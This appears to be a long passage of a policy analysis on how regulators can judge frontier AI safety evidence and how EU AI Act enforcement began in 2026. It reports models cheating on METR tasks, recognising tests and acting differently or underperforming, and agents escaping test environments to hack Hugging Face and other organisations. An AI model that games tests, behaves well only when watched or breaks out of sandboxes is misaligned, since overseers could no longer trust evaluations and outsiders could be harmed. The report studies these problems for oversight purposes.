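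A safety case combined with monitoring would still be a better model for frontier AI than a management-system certificate. Monitoring would transfer most easily, provided developers also report how much people use their models. Ten serious incidents in a million conversations would be alarming, while ten in a billion might not be. Consumer Reports asks carmakers for miles driven for the same reason. The safety case would be harder to transfer because a robotaxi company can limit its car to certain streets, but a general-purpose model has no such boundary. A developer would have to make a separate case for each severe risk or restrict what the model may do.

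### What an outside assessor needs

An assessor's independence depends partly on who pays it. PIP chose and paid its notified body, and a provider under the AI Act will do the same. The ban on simultaneous applications doesn't stop a provider from choosing the body with the most lenient reputation. An authority could instead assign assessors and pay them from a fund that all providers contribute to. This would remove assessors' reason to please the providers they assess, but providers could no longer avoid a slow or incompetent assessor.

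An independent assessor can do little without access. PIP's auditors saw what the company had prepared for them, and the FAA's engineers had an outdated account of MCAS. For AI, useful access would include the exact version on sale, the results of both failed and successful tests, and private conversations with the staff who ran them. Annex VII allows access to model parameters only as a last resort, which protects trade secrets but may delay an assessor who suspects that a model behaves differently under test.

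Competence is hard to judge from a list of qualifications. An accreditation body could give several notified bodies the same AI system, with ten faults planted in it, and compare how many each finds. Laboratories already take part in similar exercises. The results would also show whether Europe has enough people who can do the work, which is a concern because AI companies can offer the best specialists far higher salaries.

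Liability for missed faults gives assessors a reason to check carefully, but too much liability would make them unwilling to do the work. Suppose a notified body earns €200,000 for an assessment and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing a fault that causes €1 billion of damage. If it had to pay for all the damage, its expected cost would be €1 million, five times its fee, and it would refuse the work or charge far more. If it never had to pay, it could save money by checking as little as possible. The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless the state assumes the liability, but national law largely decides when a victim can claim. German and French courts reached opposite results over the same implants, so an AI assessor can't yet be sure how much a careless approval would cost it.

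## Weighing the evidence a developer offers

Even an independent assessor with full access to a model has to decide what the evidence proves. Suppose a frontier developer claims its new model doesn't materially help a novice make a pathogen. It submits a low score on a biology test, a high refusal rate and a report from an outside laboratory. All three may be accurate and the claim may still be false, for example because the test left out practical laboratory work.

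### A safety case about pathogens

In a safety case, the developer has to explain why its evidence supports the claim it wants the regulator to accept. It should also list "defeaters", which are possible facts that would undermine this argument.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in Britain's nuclear industry. A safety case covers a system only "for a given application in a given operating environment", so a case for a chatbot doesn't cover the same model once it can run laboratory equipment.

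The word "materially" needs an acceptance criterion. The developer might claim that access to this version of the model, with its safeguards, raises a novice's chance of success by no more than half compared with internet access alone. A short case could then look like this:

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer knows the ways in which a model could help, from planning to laboratory work | A risk assessment by biologists and security specialists | They overlooked one |
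| 2. Without safeguards, the model gives a novice little help with any of them | Capability tests and trials with people | The tests were faulty, or the participants used the model badly |
| 3. The safeguards block most of the help that remains | Attempts by skilled testers to get round them | An attacker finds a method that the testers didn't |
| 4. The developer will notice if step 2 or 3 stops being true | Monitoring records and past response times | Misuse looks like ordinary study |

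*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by researchers from GovAI and Britain's AI Safety Institute, follows a similar order for cyberattacks. It starts with ways of doing harm, derives "proxy tasks" that a tester can safely set, and then connects the results to the main claim.

Steps 2 and 3 can partly replace each other. If the model can't help someone cause harm, weak safeguards matter less. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early cases will rely mostly on such inability arguments. Once models are capable enough to help, developers will have to argue instead that nobody can use the capability to cause unacceptable harm.

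Feakins and co-authors come from safety engineering. One of their two main complaints about how AI researchers use the method is that researchers sometimes leave out the argument. In the cyberattack template, a claim that the system poses no risk of new kinds of attack rests directly on evidence, with no explanation of why the evidence is enough. In the pathogen case, a low score on virology questions supports step 2 only if a novice who can't get those answers from the model would fail as a result.

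The other complaint is that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of release. Engineers judge an airliner's safety by the decisions they made throughout its design as well as by its test results. For the pathogen case, a regulator could ask whether the developer removed dangerous biology from the training data, and what its managers did when an early version scored worse than expected. Without such a history, Feakins and colleagues fear "paper safety", in which the document is just a formality for approving a decision already made.

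The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt opposes safety cases. He believes they have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A team told to argue that its model is safe may well overlook reasons to think it isn't. Some AI researchers therefore want regulators to read a "risk case", which argues that the model is unsafe, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have already considered risk cases and rejected them. A regulator can get some of the benefit of a risk case by having its own staff write the last column of the table.

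### A trial with 153 novices

The most direct evidence for step 2 is a trial in which novices attempt the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public one. In summer 2025, 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience were given 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

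The participants had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless laboratory virus. The staff who judged their samples didn't know who had used AI.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More AI users succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but chance could plausibly explain that gap. They also got further in 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

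So few people finished that the main result is nearly uninformative, and it does not show that AI gives novices no help. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they actually saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

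After seeing the data, they therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The regulator's conclusion depends on how it defines "materially". If the word means tripling a novice's chance of success at a typical task, the pooled result is fairly good evidence that these models didn't do that. If it means raising the chance by more than half, the best estimate is just under that threshold but much of the interval is above it, so the developer hasn't shown that it passes.

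The trial may also understate the danger. Two-fifths of the AI users never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Someone planning an attack could also practise for longer. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

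The trial's main limitation is that it tested mid-2025 models. A regulator assessing a model released in late 2026 can reuse the trial's design but can't rely on its result. Repeating the trial would be expensive. By a standard approximation, it would need more than 600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting doubled odds at these success rates, and the developer might have replaced the model before the trial ended.

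### Three readings of one model

Capability tests are much faster, but the score can depend on a choice that has little to do with the model's ability. METR (2026), an American organisation that evaluates frontier models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs.

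GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup, and the estimate changed enormously with the way it scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
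| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

A regulator with a limit of 50 hours would pass the model on the first row, even at the top of the interval, and fail it on the estimates in the other two rows. Counting cheating as failure understates the ability of a model that could have solved the task without cheating. Counting it as success gives credit for finding an answer that wouldn't exist in real work. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating removes most of the information about long tasks.

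METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still judged, from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI that improves itself. OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores, so a regulator that accepts this judgment is relying partly on the developer's own figures.

OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but it cautions readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A regulator could reasonably use the report as expert opinion, and could also use the cheating as evidence, since a model that looks for loopholes in a test may look for them in a safeguard.

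### Tests that reject correct answers

A test's questions can also be faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that companies widely used to measure coding ability. Software marks the answers. Three expert engineers had reviewed every problem before the benchmark's release in August 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that one of its models hadn't consistently solved. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. For example, some tests required a particular function name that the task never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had requested.

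The audit covered problems that a model often failed, so the fault rate for the whole benchmark could be lower. But even 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the benchmark. If no honest solution could pass them, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

OpenAI also found an error in the opposite direction. All the frontier models it checked could reproduce some of the problems or their official solutions, evidently because they had seen them in training. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, enough to add about six points to the model's score.

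The two errors don't reliably cancel out, and which one matters more depends on the claim. A developer arguing that its model can't do something dangerous benefits from tests that reject correct answers. A regulator should have somebody read a sample of the failed answers before accepting a low score as evidence of inability. A company selling a coding assistant benefits when solutions have leaked into the training data, so a buyer should ask for results on problems written after the model was trained.

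Switching to another benchmark may not solve the problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but the news aggregator NeuronFeed reports that OpenAI later audited the benchmark and found serious flaws in about 30% of its 731 public tasks.

### Volkswagen

A well-designed test can also mislead if the company knows what it involves. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an official emissions test, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The test followed a fixed laboratory procedure. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the agency's explanation that the software detected the test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure.

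During a test, the software switched the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving it made them less effective, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. This went on for nearly seven years. The company eventually agreed to a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and several civil settlements.

Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, argue that the EPA could have anticipated this. In the 1990s, truck engine makers met a laboratory limit on emissions averaged over a set of speeds and loads. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* explains that after some time on the road, the engines' computers allegedly adjusted the fuel mix for better responsiveness instead of lower emissions. Coglianese and Nash put the excess pollution at more than a million tons. They conclude that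 a performance rule is only as effective as its test, and that regulators must keep looking for evasion.

A company can defeat a test's purpose without fraud. Coglianese calls this "teaching to the test" in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*. An AI developer would do the same if it tuned its model on the assessor's questions, which could happen under China's standard.

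DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* recounts how researchers at West Virginia University and the International Council on Clean Transportation analysed the cars' emissions in actual use in 2014. Volkswagen hadn't prepared for these measurements, and they exposed the cars. An AI regulator could likewise test a system with questions that the developer has never seen, and compare the results with samples of real conversations where privacy law allows.

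### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may learn in training to recognise when it is being tested without anybody intending it, whereas somebody at Volkswagen had to write the software that recognised emissions tests.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of models taking tests and 333 of models in real use, and asked twelve models which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The best model would therefore rate a random test as more likely to be a test than a random real conversation about 89% of the time. The newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than its predecessors.

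These scores measure what models can do when asked. Li and colleagues didn't study how often models mention unprompted that they might be in an evaluation, but they cite 2025 figures that suggest it is common. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, saw Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being in an evaluation in up to a third of runs designed to reveal scheming. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training.

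A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) discusses an Anthropic method for translating a model's internal activity into words. The translations showed signs of recognition in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and 16% of a test for destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations.

A model's ability to recognise a test matters to a regulator only if it changes what the model does. Apollo and OpenAI trained models not to act covertly against their instructions. Covert behaviour fell, but the models also became more aware of being tested. Covert behaviour rose when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and fell when they inserted such reasoning. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the test.

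*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being evaluated had at most a small effect on the answers of openly available models. The effect seems to vary with the model and the behaviour, so a regulator can't apply a standard correction.

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the "evaluation differential" as the rate of a behaviour under test minus its rate in ordinary use:

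*rate in use = rate under test − evaluation differential*

In one hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5% of tests and the limit is 10%. If being tested suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, it schemes 25% of the time in actual use, which is over the limit. Running more tests doesn't help, because the rule of three bounds the failure rate only under conditions like those of the test.

This weakens some claims more than others. If a model completes a dangerous task in a test, it can do the task, whether or not it detected that it was being tested. A claim that a model rarely misbehaves is much weaker if the model may have behaved well only because it was being tested. A claim that a model can't do something is weaker too, because the model might have deliberately underperformed. In the pathogen case, a high biology score is therefore stronger evidence of danger than a low score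 is of safety.

Regulators and developers have several partial remedies:

- **More realistic tests.** Testers can build them from real conversations and remove obvious signs of an examination. A model may still notice cues that people miss.
- **Matched comparisons.** Testers give the model the same task in a test-like setting and an ordinary one, and compare its behaviour. Some tasks have no ordinary version, and an elaborate scenario about a biological attack may exist only as a test.
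- **Looking inside the model.** Researchers can look for internal signs of recognition, or suppress them and see whether the behaviour changes. They need the developer's cooperation, and nobody is sure how reliable the methods are.
- **Reading the model's reasoning.** This catches only what the model writes down. If a developer penalises suspicious reasoning in training, the model may learn to leave it out, and METR commends OpenAI for not doing this.
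- **Monitoring real use.** This avoids the artificial setting, but the harm may come before the warning.

Developers can train against any published testing method, deliberately or not, so testers have to keep changing their methods. METR takes some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR might worry more if a later model looked much better behaved, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

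### Deciding while the doubt remains

The regulator in the pathogen case has a trial on older models, capability scores whose meaning is uncertain and a model that may recognise its tests. It can't wait for certainty. It can refuse the release or permit it with conditions, where the law allows. It can also assume the model is dangerous and require the safeguards a dangerous model would need.

OpenAI made that assumption about its own models in 2026. In February it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having "High" cyber capability as a precaution, according to the model's system card. In August, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out its unreleased model Astra reaching the "Critical" level, and had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. OpenAI formally placed Astra at that level on 1 September.

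Once a threshold is treated as crossed, the developer has to show that its safeguards work. It no longer has to show that the model is incapable, which may be impossible. In the pathogen case, the developer would drop step 2 and rely on steps 3 and 4.

Whether this is sensible depends on the cost of each error. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dangerous model would cause €10 billion of harm if released without extra safeguards. The safeguards cost €50 million, including the legitimate requests they block, and prevent 90% of the harm. Refusing the release costs €300 million in lost benefits. The expected costs are then:

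| Chance that the model is dangerous | Release without extra safeguards | Release with safeguards | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | €10 million | €51 million | €300 million |
| 5% | €500 million | €100 million | €300 million |
| 50% | €5 billion | €550 million | €300 million |

Assuming the worst and adding safeguards is the cheapest choice in the middle row, even though the model is probably harmless. But if the safeguards prevented only half of the harm, the middle figure in that row would rise to €300 million, the same as the cost of refusing. A regulator that can't estimate the danger should therefore at least find out how well the safeguards work, which skilled attackers can test before release.

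The calculation treats all harms alike, but they fall on different people. If the regulator wrongly allows a release, strangers may die, and nobody can withdraw a model whose weights have leaked. Marino and Lane likewise consider a wrong finding of compliance especially harmful. If the regulator wrongly refuses, the developer loses sales and a vaccine researcher loses a useful assistant. Those losses are hard to see, so a regulator that fears public blame will tend to be too strict. A government that wants its AI industry to grow may instead press the regulator to be lenient.

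Conditions are most useful when they address a particular doubt, which a general condition to "monitor risks" does not do. If the main doubt is whether novices could use the model better with practice, the regulator could limit the biology features to verified researchers until a new trial has results. If the doubt is whether attackers can bypass the safeguards, the regulator could require the developer to reward anyone who finds a way and to fix the flaw by a deadline.

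A regulator that assumes the worst about every model gives developers less reason to pay for good evidence, because even a careful trial would not change its decision. It can restore the incentive by stating in advance which result would let the developer relax the safeguards. For the pathogen model, that result might be an interval whose upper end stays below the limit, from an adequately sized trial of the current version with well-trained participants.

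## How the European Commission judges a frontier model

In the EU, the European Commission, mostly through its AI Office, decides whether a developer's evidence satisfies Article 55 of the AI Act. The article sets no thresholds for passing. Most of the detail comes from the voluntary Code of Practice, which lets developers set the most important limits themselves.

### What signing the code gives a developer

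Thirteen independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that developers can use the code to demonstrate compliance (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). That confirmation does not create a presumption of conformity, so a signatory can still lose in court.

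When the European Commission invited companies to sign the code, it promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow it. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, according to the text on its *Article 101* page.

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last concerns Article 55. The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed all three, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It warns that some signatories may not appear immediately, which may be why the taskforce newsletter counted 29. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that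 Meta has not signed. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

A company that doesn't sign the code has the same legal duties but must find its own way to show that it meets them. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the company compares its measures with the code's and explains the differences. For example, if a company let only its own staff test a model for dangerous abilities, it would have to explain why their results are as reliable as those of the outside evaluators that the code normally requires. The code therefore influences even the companies that reject it, much as optional guidance does. The Commission also warns that these companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

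### A hypothetical model goes through the safety chapter

Suppose a signatory plans to release a model that can write and run software, and its main worry is that criminals will use the model to break into computer networks. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* would take it through these steps:

| Step | What the company does | Who gives the vague word its meaning |
|---|---|---|
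| Safety framework | Writes down its tests, risk limits and safeguards, and gives the AI Office a copy | The code lists the topics, and the company decides what to commit to under each |
| Identifying risks | Considers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, then looks for others | The code names these four, and the company decides which others are "systemic" |
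| Analysing risks | Sets the model ten simulated break-ins, of which it completes three | Researchers, many of them at AI companies, determine the "state of the art" in testing |
| Accepting risks | Compares the result with its own limit of five break-ins | The company decides what is "acceptable" |
| Mitigations | Filters requests and reserves the strongest features for verified security firms | The company decides what is "appropriate" |
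| Outside evaluation | Has independent evaluators test the model too | The company judges who is "adequately qualified" |
| Model report | Explains to the AI Office why it considers the release acceptable | The company argues its case, and the AI Office may disagree |

The company's limit of five break-ins largely decides the outcome. For each systemic risk, the code requires the company to define measurable levels of risk, usually based on what the model can do, and to include at least one level the model has not yet reached. The company must also leave a safety margin and justify its choices. But the code doesn't specify how many break-ins are too many. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) left out key performance indicators, tightened the reporting commitments instead, and said not to expect indicators in the final version.

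A rival could set its limit at eight break-ins out of ten. If each company's model completed six, the rival's would count as acceptable, but the first company would have to add safeguards. The AI Office can object that the rival's justification is poor, but it has no number in the code to cite.

The safety margin gives the AI Office a firmer basis for judgment. Three successes in ten exercises suggest a success rate of 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%, even if the exercises are a fair sample of real networks. The test therefore can't rule out that the model would succeed more than half the time. With 30 successes in 100 exercises, the interval would run from about 21% to 40%, and the company could defend its claim much better.

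A lenient limit also weakens the later steps. The company chooses safeguards that bring the risk down to a level it considers acceptable, so if that level is too high, weak safeguards will look appropriate.

Outside evaluators can expose such a mistake, but the company normally selects them and still decides whether to release the model. Under the code, a company may also go without them if it searched early, couldn't find anyone qualified and allows for the extra uncertainty. This exception makes sense while few organisations can do the work. But a company may also fail to find qualified evaluators because it offers too little money, time or access.

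The model report resembles a safety case. The company must explain why the risks are acceptable and describe conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. For this model, one condition might be the publication of a tool that makes the model much better at break-ins. The AI Office should have the report by the time the model goes on sale, but the company can deliver it up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim version first. The AI Office may therefore still be reading the report when customers start using the model.

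METR (2025) has published a framework, written to match the code, that any developer can copy. It has sections on accepting risks, mitigations and when the developer expects to reach higher levels of risk. A shared outline makes frameworks easier to compare, but two companies could use the same outline and set very different limits.

### Models that count as "similarly safe or safer"

A developer can skip outside evaluation for a particular risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It may also be exempt from publishing summaries of its framework and model report, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

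The reference model must either have completed the code's full process, with a report to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the code came out. The developer needs to know the reference model well, which the code takes for granted if it built that model itself. It must have no good reason to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

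- The developer foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
- The developer knows of no change in its design, abilities, tools or safeguards that would be likely to increase the risk.

Suppose the company with the software model releases a successor that scores the same on break-ins but can work for days without supervision. The successor would pass on its benchmark result but probably fail the last condition, because an attacker could leave it working on many networks at once. Boeing's engineers needed a similar rule when the company expanded what MCAS could do.

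The route resembles the FDA's practice of approving medical devices by comparing them with older ones. In both, evidence about an older product reduces the testing a newer one needs. Both also accept comparisons with older products that never went through the current process. For example, devices sold in the United States before 28 May 1976 can serve as predicates, the FDA's term for the older devices in these comparisons.

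The FDA's process and the code differ most in who decides whether a product is equivalent. The FDA decides before a device goes on sale, while under the code the developer decides for its own model and the AI Office can object later.

A maker of retinal software wants its device to catch as much disease as possible, so it has every reason to prepare the device well for the test. But a developer that wants to avoid outside evaluation benefits when its model scores badly on computer break-ins, so its testers may not try very hard to bring out the model's full ability.

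The code doesn't allow a material increase in risk, so it is stricter than a rule that lets every new product be slightly worse than the last. But a developer could still treat several small increases as immaterial, and these could add up, as they can with retinal devices. The AI Office can prevent this by asking the developer to compare the new model with the last one that outside evaluators tested.

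### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The Commission's powers began on 2 August 2026, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that models already on the market a year earlier have a transition period until August 2027.

If the AI Office doubts the result of the ten break-ins, the Commission can go through four increasingly serious steps:

1. It requests documents or information, such as records of the seven failed attempts.
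2. If the answers are insufficient, or it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it evaluates the model itself or appoints independent experts to do so.
3. It requires the company to comply with the Act, add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.
4. It fines the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can fine a company up to €15 million, or up to 3% of its turnover if that turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could pay up to €900 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days to reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

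*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the rules for evaluations. The European Commission can demand access to the model's weights and source code, and as much access as the company's own employees have. It can also require the company to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, which stops the company from learning the test questions and training its next model on them. Evaluators may also inspect and modify the system's state while it runs, which could help them check whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

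Frontier models need no approval in the EU, but in an emergency the Commission can keep one off the market before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it must see a risk of serious damage and have preliminary evidence of an infringement.

Some grounds for a fine are much easier to prove than others. To fine a company for inadequate cybersecurity, the Commission must establish what "adequate" means. It does not have to do so to fine a company that intentionally or negligently ignores a request, gives a misleading answer or refuses access to a model.

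### The first requests

The AI Office's first requests are reported as sent on either 24 or 29 August 2026, and the earlier date is more credible. It comes from Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models. Mondaq's date of 29 August can't be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that the Commission had already sent the requests. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, which *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (AFP, 2026) places on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

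Companies probably had to answer the letters, despite the title "Simple request for information". Mondaq calls the requests legally binding. It explains that the Act distinguishes between simple requests, which a company may ignore, and requests by formal decision, but that this distinction applies to certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Requests to providers of general-purpose models fall under a different article, and the Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply with one.

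The AI Office asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55. According to Nemko Digital, it asked what access they gave outside evaluators, what they did about the evaluators' safety recommendations and how they monitored their models after release. These are good opening questions because they mostly concern facts a company can document, and the AI Office can compare the answers.

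Two incidents that summer made the questions more specific. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* explains that a testing partner had misconfigured the environment, so the model had real internet access in what should have been a simulation.

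OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission before they told the public, according to officials in a report on Euronext. The AI Office still found the documents they had voluntarily disclosed insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Virkkunen said in November that companies had replied to the August requests and that the AI Office was analysing the answers. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Office had sent the two companies further questions on 6 November.

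The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which of them had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safeguards. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Virkkunen confirmed the two companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, but said the office still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. This is a serious problem because the system relies on developers to report incidents. The code's shortest deadline, two days for incidents that affect critical infrastructure, is of little use if the developer hasn't noticed the incident.

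KultureGeek reports that the Commission received the replies on 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced an evaluation of a model, a corrective measure or a fine under these powers.

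### Whether the law covers a test that goes wrong

Before the Commission can decide whether the companies' precautions were adequate, it must establish that Article 55 applied to the tests. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Yet Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. Legal experts disagree about how to reconcile the two provisions.

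The companies can argue that the exclusion would have very little effect if ordinary pre-release testing could lead to a fine. Legislators wanted to ensure that researchers could discover dangerous behaviour in a laboratory without first complying with rules for finished products.

The Commission can reply that Article 55 mentions development, and that the article is meant to protect people outside the company. Hugging Face suffered a real intrusion even though OpenAI intended only a test. People who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. On that view, the Commission would examine how the company assessed and contained the danger, and the research itself would remain lawful.

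The exclusion covers only work done before a model is on the market, so the Commission's argument is stronger if the model was already on the market when it was tested and weaker if the company never released it. The code commits signatories to assessing risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but it can't extend the Act. A signatory that broke this commitment might lose the benefits of signing, but the Commission would still need an infringement of the Act to fine it for poor risk assessment.

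### Dialogue or early enforcement

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with developers. The arguments for starting with principles support such dialogue while the science is immature. For example, nobody has established how many simulated break-ins correspond to a given risk of real attacks. MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic want industry to lead work on safety standards.

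Developers also have an interest in limits they can meet. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that providers' discretion, together with industry's role in writing standards, could weaken the constraints on AI agents.

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk, and other groups urged the Commission to use its powers early and actively. Its policy lead, Chloé Touzet, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She suggested starting with the few developers of the most capable models and dangers such as cyberattacks, but warned against ignoring biological risks and loss of control just because no visible "warning shot" had occurred. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, other groups and researchers asked EU leaders to support every available measure, up to fines and withdrawal from the market. They also wanted the EU to verify the computing power and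 test results that developers report, since the most demanding duties depend on those reports.

The AI Office should check companies' factual claims even though the science is immature. It can find out whether outside evaluators had the access that a company described, whether the company left failed tests out of its report, and whether it reported an incident on time. It could enforce these points strictly now and continue to discuss the limits. Until the science matures, it has good reason not to fine a company for choosing a limit of five break-ins instead of three.

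Early enforcement could discourage companies from disclosing problems if it fell mainly on those that do. Virkkunen said other companies had also had incidents, but the announced follow-up questions went only to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission could reduce this risk by questioning the others too, and by treating late or incomplete reports more severely than prompt, complete ones.

Politics may also affect the timing. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, and proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could add to the dispute. A long delay might look like a concession to Washington. Proceedings opened in December or January would still fall within Touzet's first six months.

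### Whether the AI Office has the people

In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that its duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 developers, according to a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. With 15 developers, the safety team would have about two and a half people for each if it did no other work. The chairs also warned that the computing threshold might soon cover models that are no longer among the most advanced. If the threshold doesn't change, the AI Office will have to spend some of its time on less dangerous models or openly decide to give them little attention.

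The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to the compliance and safety teams, those teams would have 110 people in total. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the Swiss organisation Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

Until recently, an even more basic problem was getting access to models. In May 2026, OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but after four or five meetings with Anthropic the Commission couldn't say whether it would get access to Mythos, the model that had set off a debate about cyberattacks. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* describes how much European regulators depended on such offers. The Commission can now demand access, and it is building its own secure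 environments for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These environments will need very good security, because a regulator holding the weights of several frontier models is an attractive target for thieves.

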